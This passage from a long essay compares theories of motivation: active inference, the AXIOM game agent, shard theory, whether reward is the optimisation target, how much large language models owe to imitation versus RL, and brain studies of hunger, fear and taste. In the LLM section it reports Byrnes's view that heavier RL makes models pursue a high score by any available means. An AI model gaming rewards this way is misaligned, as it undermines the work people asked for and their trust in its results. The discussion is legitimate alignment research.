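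A reward maximiser will also look for useful information if it plans far enough ahead. If the fox had twenty steps at these bushes, it would satisfy its preferences better by climbing first, even if it placed no value on information itself, because it would then choose the right bush every time. The information term matters most for agents that plan only a little way ahead, and for information that the agent can't foresee using.

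In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021), Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley raised a more basic doubt about whether expected free energy follows from the principle of minimising free energy. They argued that the most natural way to extend variational free energy into the future gives a quantity that discourages exploration. If they are right, curiosity does not follow from the principle, and Friston and his colleagues added it when they chose which quantity the agent should minimise. Millidge and his co-authors proposed a different quantity that keeps the curiosity and starts from the gap between predicted and desired futures.

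### Why not sit in a dark room?

An animal that wants to avoid surprise should apparently find a dark, quiet place and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, in the form of a conversation in which Friston speaks as a physicist, Thornton as an information theorist and Clark as a philosopher.

Friston replies that surprise depends on the model as well as on the sensations. A person's model predicts light, company and regular meals, so a week in a dark room would be extremely surprising, even though the room has very little variety. He compares it to arriving for a football match and finding the ground empty. Some animals live in caves, and their models predict darkness.

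This answers the objection as critics usually put it, but only by relying on what the model contains. Thornton argues that the theory falsely predicts that agents will hide in the dark if they have no particular model, and is compatible with any behaviour if the model can contain anything. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, which all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot does nothing. Another crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges, and a third wanders off and ends up watching a tartan flag in a back room. The last recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

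Friston answers that evolution would select the robot whose model had the lowest average surprise, and he treats this selection as free-energy minimisation on a longer timescale. Clark agrees that selection would narrow the choice, but he doubts that an environment determines a single best inhabitant, because many species share a woodland, each adapted in its own way. He also thinks much of the human mind may reflect accidents of history.

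Friston compares his principle to the principle of least action in physics, which describes the path of a planet only when combined with the masses and starting positions. Likewise, anyone who applies active inference needs to know what the agent prefers. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room problem as several worries, including whether the theory can specify the surroundings that an animal seeks instead. Friston's reply explains why people leave the room but not where they will go. Evolution has supplied animals with preferences, but a machine's designers have to supply the preferences or a way of acquiring them.

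*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that an agent that minimises free energy but has no preferences ends up only with accurate beliefs about its surroundings. This may adequately describe a volunteer who judges which way dots drift on a screen and doesn't care about the answer. An animal in the wild also has to reach the conditions it needs, and in the theory only its preferences make it do so.

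### When preferences turn into rewards

Da Costa and colleagues show how to convert any reward function R into preferences:

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR)

The sum runs over all possible states so the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly the agent favours rewarding states. Taking logarithms gives log C(s) = βR(s) − a constant. If the agent knows exactly where each action leads, there is nothing to learn, and the action with the lowest expected free energy is the one with the highest reward.

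The value of β matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a feast has a reward of 2, a snack 1 and nothing 0. Plan A always leads to a feast. Plan B leads to a feast with probability 0.7 and a snack with probability 0.3. An RL agent would choose A, because its expected reward is 2, while B's is 1.7. The table uses natural logarithms.

| β | Preferred share of feasts | Preferred share of snacks | G for plan A | G for plan B | Choice |
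|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | A |

With β at 1, the active inference agent chooses plan B, which has less reward, because it is trying to match a distribution rather than maximise reward. In its preferred distribution, it gets a feast about two-thirds of the time and a snack about a quarter of the time, and plan B comes closer to this than plan A. With β at 3, nearly all the preference is for feasts, so the agent chooses plan A. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy is always one that maximises expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent takes the one that keeps the most options open.

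In standard active inference, the agent judges a first action by averaging over all the plans that begin with it, including continuations it would later reject. Da Costa and colleagues find that this guarantees the best action only when the agent plans a single step ahead. In a newer version, sophisticated inference, the agent assumes it will choose well at every later step. In the same limit of large β, this version is optimal over any finite number of steps and coincides with backward induction. The proofs assume that the agent already knows how the world responds to its actions and which states are rewarding.

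Supporters of active inference can fairly call reward maximisation a special case of the theory. Removing the information gain from its formula leaves the expected utility of economics, while removing the preferences leaves only curiosity. But any reward function can also be converted into a set of preferences, which weakens the claim that no reward is needed. The designer still faces the problem of motivation when choosing the preferences, C, and one who doesn't know what reward to write for a household robot doesn't know what preferences to write either.

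Preferences over observations are also a problem because a robot that preferred to see smiling faces could satisfy that preference by looking at photographs. Preferences over states of the world would avoid this, but they would face the same obstacle as LeCun's social drives, because both depend on how a learned model represents people.

Designers might not need to write the preferences at all. In *Active inference*, Noor Sajid and colleagues (2019) treat reward as one more observation, which an agent may or may not prefer. They compared active inference agents with two kinds of RL agent in a simple simulated environment. In one scenario the active inference agents had no preference about reward, and in another they learned their preferences. The comparison supports the claim that an agent can behave sensibly without a reward signal, but it doesn't show that learned preferences would be good.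 If an agent comes to prefer whatever it observes often, one that starts out among broken machines may learn to prefer that they stay broken.

### AXIOM and its ten games

Researchers have mostly tried active inference on small tasks, with a model built by hand for each one. VERSES, an AI company that develops Friston's ideas, has tried to make it more general. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns to play simple video games from pixels, without a neural network. AXIOM divides each frame into objects and learns a shared set of motions for them, such as falling or bouncing. It also learns which encounters between objects change their motion or bring a reward. It adds a component to its model when no existing one fits a new observation, and every 500 frames it tries to merge components.

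The VERSES team tested AXIOM on ten games of their own design, including one like Pong and one about crossing a busy road (Cross). They compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two RL agents that use neural networks and learn from relatively little experience. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
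|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM scored higher than both RL agents in six games, equalled the better one in two, and came last in Cross and Drive, although the team write that it did at least as well as the RL agents in every game. Its model was also smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. However, the games fit AXIOM's built-in assumptions well, because they consist of plain coloured shapes that mostly move smoothly and interact only occasionally. In games where the RL agents seemed to do no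 better than chance after 10,000 steps, the team confirmed that the agents improved with more practice.

AXIOM's preferences are much less novel. Each game gives +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. At every step, AXIOM simulates up to 512 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long, and scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus 0.1 times its information gain. Its preferences are therefore an ordinary reward, set by the people who wrote the games. They also had to choose the 0.1, which sets how much information gain counts relative to reward. In theory, measuring information and preferences in the same unit should have made that choice unnecessary.

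When the team removed the information gain, the average score rose in eight of the ten games. Most of these changes were no larger than the usual variation between runs, but the improvements in Cross and Drive were clear. The team explain that curiosity can draw the agent towards situations that are informative but bring punishment. When they stopped AXIOM from merging components, its score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM's fast learning seems to come far more from its model of objects than from active inference's account of motivation. Without the information gain, AXIOM is in effect an RL agent that plans with this model, and it still beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in nine of the ten games.

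## The view that most motivation is learned

Some researchers think that people are born with a few drives, but that most of what an adult wants is learned rather than determined by a fixed reward or set of preferences. Some of them also doubt that a mind has separate parts for thinking and wanting.

People who hold this view argue first that drives such as hunger and thirst can't easily explain much of adult life. These drives fade soon after a meal and a drink, but someone may spend thirty years restoring a cathedral. One critic of Byrnes has argued in online discussion that the brain learns mainly from a general drive for control, called empowerment, and that nearly all human values are concepts people learn from their society. Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the later state of the world, so it is high when different actions reliably lead to different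 results. Byrnes agrees that people have a drive roughly like this, but he doubts that it explains why they want to impress their friends. Empowerment also gives an agent no reason to prefer one result to another once it can bring about either.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, proposed shard theory in 2022. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, they say they think a human value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that rewards build up and that becomes active in certain contexts. For example, a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles, which triggers a reward. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell the joke. After many such events, she has a friendship shard that affects what she does around her friends but has little effect on how she fills in a tax return.

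The theory needs only simple rewards, such as those for sugar, warmth or a smile, and genes don't have to specify friendship. Pope and Turner also assume that most of the brain learns from scratch. They disagree with Byrnes more about how much the built-in rewards explain than about anatomy.

Suppose a one-year-old girl picks up a sweet because it is shiny and puts it in her mouth, as she does with most things. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever her brain was doing just before, including making her reach for a bright wrapper. She now has a habit, but it works only when a sweet is in front of her.

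By age three, she knows which cupboard the sweets are in. One day she happens to think of the cupboard and walks to it, and the sugar strengthens both the thought and the walk. She can now pursue sweets from another room, so she has something much closer to a goal. Her grandmother smiles whenever she shares her toys, and those smiles strengthen the thoughts that lead to sharing.

At a party, there is one sweet left and her cousin is crying. One shard favours eating the sweet and another favours giving it away, and her choice depends on how strongly the scene activates each of them. She may share if her grandmother is watching and eat the sweet if nobody is. Twenty years later, her built-in reward for sugar has barely changed, so sugar still tastes good to her. But her shards have changed a great deal, and she is now training as a dentist and doesn't keep sweets in the house.

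The account does not easily explain why a child who has eaten her fill of sweets loses interest in them. Every sweet she ate brought a reward and should have strengthened the habit. Pope and Turner could answer that a full stomach is part of the context, but then the state of her body affects each decision directly, much as it does in Byrnes's account.

*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with what psychologists know about learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but it leaves out top-down influences, which can make values less tied to particular situations. For example, the trainee dentist might have given up sweets in one afternoon after reading about tooth decay. Her decision would have applied in shops, at parties and at home, even though no reward had changed her habits in those places.

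### Reward as a cause of motives

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that a trained agent will not, in general, aim at reward. He thinks reinforcement learning rarely produces a "reward optimizer", his term for an agent that would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, such an agent would choose the reward of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

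His argument depends on what reward does during training. One of the simplest methods he discusses uses this rule:

θ ← θ + αr∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the agent, and r is the reward. ∇log π(a|s) is the change to those numbers that would make the action more likely. Suppose a robot is equally likely to put a can in the bin or leave it on the floor. If α and r are both 1, binning the can once raises the probability of doing so again from 50% to 73%, and binning it a second time raises it to 82%. The reward only sets the size of the change, so the robot can learn this way without any concept of reward.

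Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish as it works, so the training strengthens its tendencies to find rubbish and put it away. Later, the robot learns what the button does. Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, which would leave rubbish on the floor.

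A critic might expect the robot to learn early on that tidying leads to reward, and then to tidy for that reason. Turner replied that in a room with blue walls, it might just as well learn to tidy in order to see a blue wall. He also rejected the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge* (2016) similarly describes human pleasure as a signal that helps people learn which outcomes to pursue, and says that only a true hedonist makes pleasure itself the goal.

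In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free methods, in which an agent doesn't plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an earlier objection by the writer Gwern Branwen that many RL algorithms do aim at reward. AlphaZero, for instance, searches for moves that lead to a win, which is what its reward measures. Turner expects his main lessons to hold for planners too, but he has not shown that they do. This is a serious gap for brain-like AGI, which would plan. He has also conceded that in 2022 he did not foresee the effect of training on text. A language model is trained on text about rewards before its RL begins, so it may already have thoughts about them that RL can strengthen.

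### Targets that people learn

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), start from what they call the reward paradox. A program playing a video game gets points, but an animal eating an apple gets only a taste, and its brain has to work out what that taste is worth. Evolution may have fixed the answer for basic needs, but a fixed rule for food could hardly explain why a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian or to a student who is nervous before an exam.

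Their solution extends Keramati and Gutkin's formula, in which reward is a fall in the distance from a set point. They suggest that people learn new set points for things like savings, moral worth and professional status. In their example, a school student decides to become a lawyer without comparing every possible future. She then tries to get closer to that goal by applying to law school, studying for her exams and perhaps seeing less of her friends. The fox came to value places because they led to a reward, whereas the student finds progress rewarding because she has already adopted the goal.

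Juechems tested part of this idea by asking people to fill a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their earnings depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Their choices depended about equally on how unbalanced the zoo was and on how many of each animal were on offer. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that neuroscientists associate with value, tracked how much a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals.

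Other researchers have found that value signals depend on the current goal. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino, 2021) found that prefrontal areas represented identical items differently according to how useful they had been for a particular goal. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (2019), people had to pick either the best or the worst item in a set. How quickly they decided depended on how well the items fitted the instruction rather than on how rewarding they were.

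These experiments make it harder to believe that the cortex only describes the world while something else determines what matters. But they can't show where goals come from, because the experimenters supplied the goals. In the zoo task, they also paid people to keep the numbers balanced. Juechems and Summerfield accept that their theory doesn't explain everything, such as why hungry animals will drink saccharine water, which has no nutritional value. They also don't explain why the student picked law. Byrnes could say that the idea of being a lawyer appealed to her because of innate social drives, and their results don't rule that out.

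### Values from other people

The student could not have wanted to be a lawyer in a society without lawyers. Some critics of shard theory therefore think it puts too much weight on each person's rewards and too little on culture. In their view, large groups need shared ideas of duty and fairness to stay together, and these ideas developed over many generations. Children absorb them mostly through language, by learning which words and judgements go together. Innate drives give a few of the words their first emotional force, and language extends that force to abstractions such as justice.

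The view that most motivation is learned explains the variety in what people want better than a list of innate drives does. Babies everywhere like sugar and dislike pain, but some grow up to regard cows as sacred and others to raise them for beef. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that children learn even some of their ways of thinking, including the ability to imitate, from the people around them.

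One supporter of the cultural argument suggested to Byrnes that infants learn that hidden objects still exist by living among adults who take it for granted. Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks behave as if they know this without ever having met another animal. His better reply is that values differ from beliefs. A child might absorb a belief that nobody around her questions, but children in every culture think of lying, so she has to choose honesty repeatedly, and she will do so only if something makes her want to.

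Byrnes thinks people copy each other for two reasons. One is to get something they already want, as when a boy who wants an apple copies a friend who has found some in a cupboard. The other is that they admire the people they copy, as when a boy takes up skateboarding because children he looks up to do it. Such admiration requires caring about other people, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. Heyes thinks genes make human babies unusually sociable and attentive to faces and voices. The cultural argument therefore depends on at least a small innate social drive, though culture could still determine nearly everything the drive leads people to value.

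### Language models as agents without a drive module

Large language models (LLMs) are the best current example of systems that pursue goals without a separate source of motivation. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. Developers then usually train it to imitate selected examples of good answers. Finally, they use RL, with rewards based on people's judgements or automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

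If a user asks a trained model to find a train to Leeds, it can break the request into steps, search timetables and try another route when the first is full. It doesn't need a reward function running while it does this. The same network stores its knowledge of trains and its tendency to be helpful, so there is no separate drive module that could be removed while leaving the knowledge intact. The model gets its immediate goal from the user's instruction, which it tends to follow because of its training.

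Byrnes gives an example of how imitation can produce a goal. A model that has only been pretrained may continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, although it has no coat and isn't yet pursuing anything. If developers connect such a model to tools, the same kind of prediction can become an action, such as turning up the heating.

*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) contrasts LLMs with a brain-like AGI. An LLM produces skilful output mostly because a human would have written something similar, whereas a brain-like AGI would act on a plan because its past and current rewards made it want to. A person can predict a rude remark without making it, but a model trained only to predict text will produce the remark it predicts.

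*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that early training affects a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge. Adding invented examples of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text notably improved the models' behaviour. It also cites Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models resist further training and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining.

### How much comes from imitation

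In July 2026, Byrnes argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that people overestimate how much of an LLM's ability comes from RL with automatic checks. He compares the size of RL's contribution to an elephant and imitation's to Mount Everest.

A model gets a correction for every piece of text it predicts, but in this kind of RL it may write thousands of words before it gets a single reward. Byrnes estimates that even if RL took up half the computing used in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also points out that models still write their reasoning in largely readable language. The reward generally depends on the final answer, so extensive RL should have made the reasoning drift towards gibberish.

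In his made-up example, imitation raises the probability that a network completes a task from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, and RL then raises it to 90%. Imitation supplies about 322 bits of improvement and RL about 10, although users would notice only the last 10. This fits Yue and colleagues' (2025) finding that models without RL could generally solve the same problems as models with it if they had up to about a thousand attempts. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds that the usual RL setup for LLMs, in which the model's situation is simply the text so far, makes the problem so simple that it hardly needs RL methods.

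Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree, reporting that prolonged RL let models solve problems that the original models never solved. Byrnes is not convinced. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. This improvement would look like a new ability even though the model could already take every step. He admits that the studies on both sides used older, openly available models, so they may not apply to the best models of 2026.

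The most important objection came from a reader of his essay, who argued that some bits of information matter far more than others. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, that have almost nothing to do with its goals. The goals themselves might take up very little information. Byrnes's own Othello example supports this, since reversing the agent's aim took only a tiny change to the program. Another reader pointed out that reasoning can stay readable while the process behind it changes a great deal.

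Byrnes replied that pretraining supplies goal-like behaviour as well as facts, as in the coat example. He meant only that RL has not totally transformed the models. He conceded that he can't calculate how quickly RL would wear away the decent behaviour that models pick up from people. He expects more RL to make models more ruthless, and thinks this has already begun. The 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says had no RL, behaved badly in a recognisably human way, while recent models more often pursue a high score by any available means.

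Byrnes has a good case that imitation supplies most of what LLMs can do, but the objection seems right that the number of bits from each training stage is a poor measure of its effect on motives. Experiments that change one stage and then observe the model's behaviour, such as those in *Alignment Pretraining*, provide much better evidence of that effect.

LLMs also can't show that minds could do without innate drives, because the people who wrote their training text had those drives. When a model comforts a grieving user, it draws on the words of people who cared about somebody. A developer may be happy for an LLM to get its motives this way, but a brain-like AGI that learned mainly from its own experience would not get them just by reading, just as a historian can read about the Vikings' motives without coming to share them.

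### Evidence that could decide the matter

Shard theory is hard to test directly because a person's shards depend on the details of a long history of rewards. Its defenders say the best way to refute it is to attack its assumptions. It would fail if brains did not use RL, and would explain much less if evolution had equipped the cortex with many specialised modules.

A more practical test would be to keep an LLM's pretraining the same and greatly increase its RL. If models still had broadly human motives after gaining most of their abilities from RL, this would support the view that early learning fixes what an agent wants. If they increasingly pursued the score at the expense of everything else, this would support Byrnes's view.

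A harder experiment would be to raise a capable learner among people, with a reward that includes curiosity but no social term, and without pretraining on human text. If the learner came to care what people thought of it even when their opinions did not affect its other aims, Byrnes would have to give up much of his account. The simulated agents ignored a hungry partner until researchers added the partner's needs to their drive. This is weak evidence that the learner would not come to care, since those agents had no language or culture to learn from.

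## Is motivation separate from learning in real brains?

Byrnes claims that animals have sources of reward that are hardwired rather than learned, and that these sources lie only in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A hardwired source of reward in the cortex would refute the second claim but not the first.

### Switching hunger on

AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, become more active when a mouse has gone without food. Researchers can genetically alter these cells so that light or a drug activates them. When researchers activate the cells, a mouse that has just eaten its fill starts eating ravenously.

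Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found that mice avoided this activity and came to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing the cells. The cells' activity also dropped rapidly when the mice noticed signs of food. On this evidence, hunger is an unpleasant signal, and mice learn to like whatever reduces it, much as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula.

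But the cells often go quiet before the first bite, so it is odd that they can drive a whole meal. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) activated the cells for an hour in well-fed mice with no food in the cage, then stopped the stimulation and brought food. The mice ate nearly as much as after a night's fast. Every mouse overate on its first trial, so the effect required no training. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Stimulating thirst neurons in advance had no such lasting effect on drinking. Chen and colleagues concluded that the hunger cells send a positive signal, which seems to contradict Betley's result.

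Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, think both accounts can be right, since hunger could be unpleasant in itself and also make eating more rewarding. They recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower part of the striatum. Activating the hunger cells did not raise the overall dopamine level by itself, but it strongly amplified the dopamine response to food and reduced the response to cocaine. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on dopamine recordings rather than a repeat of the earlier tests of what mice avoid and seek.

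The same experiments show how much hunger depends on learning. The mice's dopamine response to unfamiliar chocolate pellets was modest at first and grew substantially once they had some experience of them. The hypothalamus can make food more rewarding, but the mouse has to learn which objects are food.

Mice don't always need these cells to eat. According to the review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (2017), adult mice starve to death if researchers destroy the cells, but mice that lose them as newborns eat almost normally. A young brain can apparently develop another way to make the animal eat.

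### A lever that predicts disgusting salt

An experiment on rats provides even better evidence that some values don't come from experience. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. When one lever slid out of the wall, the rats got a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to retreat from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

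After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produce a craving for salt. These rats had never lacked salt before, because laboratory rat food contains plenty of it. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid.

| What the lever predicted | Normal salt level | First test when short of salt |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong salt | Rats turned away | Rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it |
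| Sugar | Rats approached | No change |
| Nothing | Rats mostly ignored it | No change |

The change came the first time the salt lever appeared, before any rat had tasted the salt while in its new state. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, the lever attracted them much less.

The simplest TD learner could not do this. Suppose its value for the lever is −10 and the salt, now pleasant, brings a reward of 10. On the first test, the lever's value would still be −10, so a rat that learned this way would stay away. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value would rise to 0 after one taste of the salt and to 5 after two.

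A planner with a world model could do better, because it would predict that the lever leads to salt and then reevaluate salt. But that evaluation would have to reflect that salt is good for an animal that lacks it, which these rats had had no chance to learn. This fits well with Byrnes's account, in which a learned part predicts a salty taste and a hardwired part that monitors the body determines whether that taste is welcome. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to see a metal lever as attractive. However, the lever that predicted nothing did not become attractive.

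The experiment is less informative about where in the brain salt's new value was determined. In separate rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. The lever and the salt shortage together raised Fos most in the nucleus accumbens, by 1,700%, and also raised it in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. Salt shortage alone had smaller effects in fewer regions. Byrnes counts the accumbens as a learning region because it is part of the striatum. However, Fos shows only which cells were active, not which ones determined that salt was now good.

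### A shadow overhead

Byrnes's favourite example of a hardwired circuit is the one that makes a mouse run from a diving bird. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) projected an expanding dark disc above 58 male mice that had never seen one. Of these, 44 fled and then froze, and the other 14 froze straight away. The mice typically reacted within about a sixth of a second.

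The researchers then blocked the output of one type of cell in the superior colliculus. The mice still reacted, but they fled more slowly and moved more when they should have been frozen. These cells feed two pathways. Activating one made mice flee and then freeze, while activating the other made them freeze at once.

So far this is what Byrnes would predict, but one of these pathways runs through the amygdala. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, made mice freeze by stimulating the colliculus directly. When they shut down part of the amygdala with a drug beforehand, none of the seven mice froze. A day later, when the drug had worn off, the stimulation worked again. Destroying the amygdala also eliminated the mice's defensive reactions to the disc.

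This result is awkward for Byrnes, who classifies the amygdala as a learning region. A region that produces nothing useful until it is trained should not be essential to a reaction the mouse has never practised. He could reply that these were adult mice, whose amygdalas might already have learned from other frights to turn any alarm signal from the midbrain into freezing. He could also reclassify part of the amygdala, as he did with the pallidum. The data from Wei and colleagues are compatible with either reply, but repeatedly reclassifying regions makes the theory harder to test.

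Experience can also suppress the reaction. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (2022) reports that after mice saw 24 expanding discs that contrasted more and more strongly with the background, they fled in only 6 of 177 trials. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (2025) reports that a group of cells in the hippocampus was necessary for a learned fear of the disc but not for the innate one. This supports a division between hardwired and learned fear, but the midbrain's response to the disc also weakened with repetition, so the hardwired part was not entirely fixed.

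Fleeing is also only a reaction, and a smoke alarm reacts to smoke without wanting anything. The disc experiments therefore show less about motivation than the salt experiment, in which rats sought out something they had previously avoided.

### Life without a cortex

Another way to find out where drives come from is to remove the cortex and see which ones remain. *Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy* (Bjursten, Norrsell and Norrsell, 1976) describes cats whose cortex was removed when they were kittens. The cats ate, drank and groomed themselves, and females mated and looked after their young.

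In 1981, Murphy, MacLean and Hamilton reported similar results in hamsters that had lost the neocortex at birth. The hamsters developed all the behaviour typical of their species. Those whose damage extended to the cingulate cortex, on the brain's inner surface, and the hippocampus below it did not play and were worse mothers. The experiment could not show whether those regions supply the urge to play or just the abilities that playing requires.

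In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren studied rats whose brainstem they had disconnected from everything above it. These rats still swallowed sugar water and rejected bitter quinine, but they would not look for food and had to be fed by tube. Grill and his colleagues later found that such rats did not consume more salt when they were short of it. The brainstem alone is therefore enough for a rat to accept or reject a taste, but a salt craving also needs something higher in the brain, possibly the hypothalamus.

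This evidence makes it very unlikely that the basic drives originate in the cortex. It doesn't show exactly where they originate, because the cats and hamsters kept most of the striatum and amygdala. The cortex could also add drives of its own, which would be hard to notice in an animal that was still eating and mating.

### Patients who can think but don't want

Brain damage sometimes removes a person's motivation but leaves their intellect largely intact. In 1984, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three such patients, one of whom had fallen ill after a wasp sting and two after carbon monoxide poisoning. They could move normally and did well on intelligence tests. When left alone, they would do nothing for hours and reported having no thoughts, but they acted if somebody prompted them. Neurologists now call this auto-activation deficit.

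In 2008, Liane Schmidt and her colleagues had more of these patients squeeze a handle to win money. The patients squeezed harder when told to, but not when more money was at stake. Their skin still responded to the larger sums, which suggests that they registered the value of the money but could not convert it into effort.

The damage in this condition affects the striatum, the pallidum or both. Byrnes assigns the striatum to the learning subsystem and parts of the pallidum to the brainstem side, so these cases show that motivation can fail separately, but not which subsystem it comes from. Damage to a structure could stop motivation even if motivation originates elsewhere.

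A rare genetic disease destroyed patient S.M.'s amygdala on both sides of her brain, but her intelligence is in the normal range. She had said that she hated snakes, but when Justin Feinstein and his colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop in 2011, she held one and repeatedly asked to touch the more dangerous ones. She also walked through a haunted house attraction without fear.

People can evidently feel intense fear without an amygdala when the threat comes from inside the body. In 2013, Feinstein's team asked S.M. and two other people with similar damage to breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three had panic attacks, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. The amygdala seems to be necessary for connecting sights and sounds to fear, which is close to the role Byrnes gives it. The evidence is limited to three patients because the disease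 is rare.

Psychopathy is a less clear example, because it does not follow from damage to a known brain region. Psychopathy scores are at most weakly related to intelligence. In 2013, Harma Meffert and her colleagues scanned 18 psychopathic offenders while they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. Brain regions that are active when people feel touch or pain themselves responded less in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked everyone to try to empathise, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders seemed able to represent other people's feelings but less inclined to do so spontaneously. This supports a distinction between social understanding and social motivation, though brain scans measure both only indirectly.

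### Pleasure and taste in the cortex

Some of the best evidence against a clean division between motivation and learning comes from the cortex. Understanding it requires separating three meanings of "reward". In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) call them "liking", the pleasure of an outcome; "wanting", its pull on behaviour; and learning what predicts it. They measure liking by watching a rat's face, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

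Daniel Castro and Kent Berridge injected tiny amounts of opioid drugs or orexin, a chemical the hypothalamus produces, into different parts of the rat cortex. *Opioid and orexin hedonic hotspots in rat orbitofrontal cortex and insula* (2017) reports that the injections increased liking for sugar at two sites and reduced it in a strip between them. The cortex can therefore turn pleasure up or down, so it does more than passively map the world.

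The pleasure may not begin in the cortex. Grill and Norgren's rats still responded to sugar with no working connection to it, so the cortical sites may only adjust a reaction that the brainstem produces. In Byrnes's account, the learning regions can also influence the hardwired ones, since the scorecard of predictions helps determine the response to every thought.

Experiments on taste are a bigger problem for Byrnes. In 2015, researchers in Charles Zuker's laboratory at Columbia University used light to activate a patch of mouse cortex that responds to sweet tastes. The mice licked plain water eagerly, as if it were sweet. When the researchers activated a patch for bitter tastes, the mice stopped licking and gaped. The team regarded these responses as innate. If every mouse is born with a "sweet" patch in the same place, genes could connect it directly to attraction. Byrnes argues that genes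 can't do this in the visual cortex, because learning determines what each cell there represents.

Zuker's finding is disputed. In 2021, Ke Chen, Joshua Kogan and Alfredo Fontanini recorded from mouse taste cortex and found cells for different tastes mixed together rather than in separate patches. Zuker's mice were also not newborns, so they had already had many chances to associate a sweet taste with food. Even if Zuker is right, taste may be a special case. The tongue has a separate type of receptor cell for each of a few basic tastes, so genes could keep the wiring separate all the way to the cortex, but concerns such as debt or popularity have no receptor cells of their own.

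### What dopamine carries

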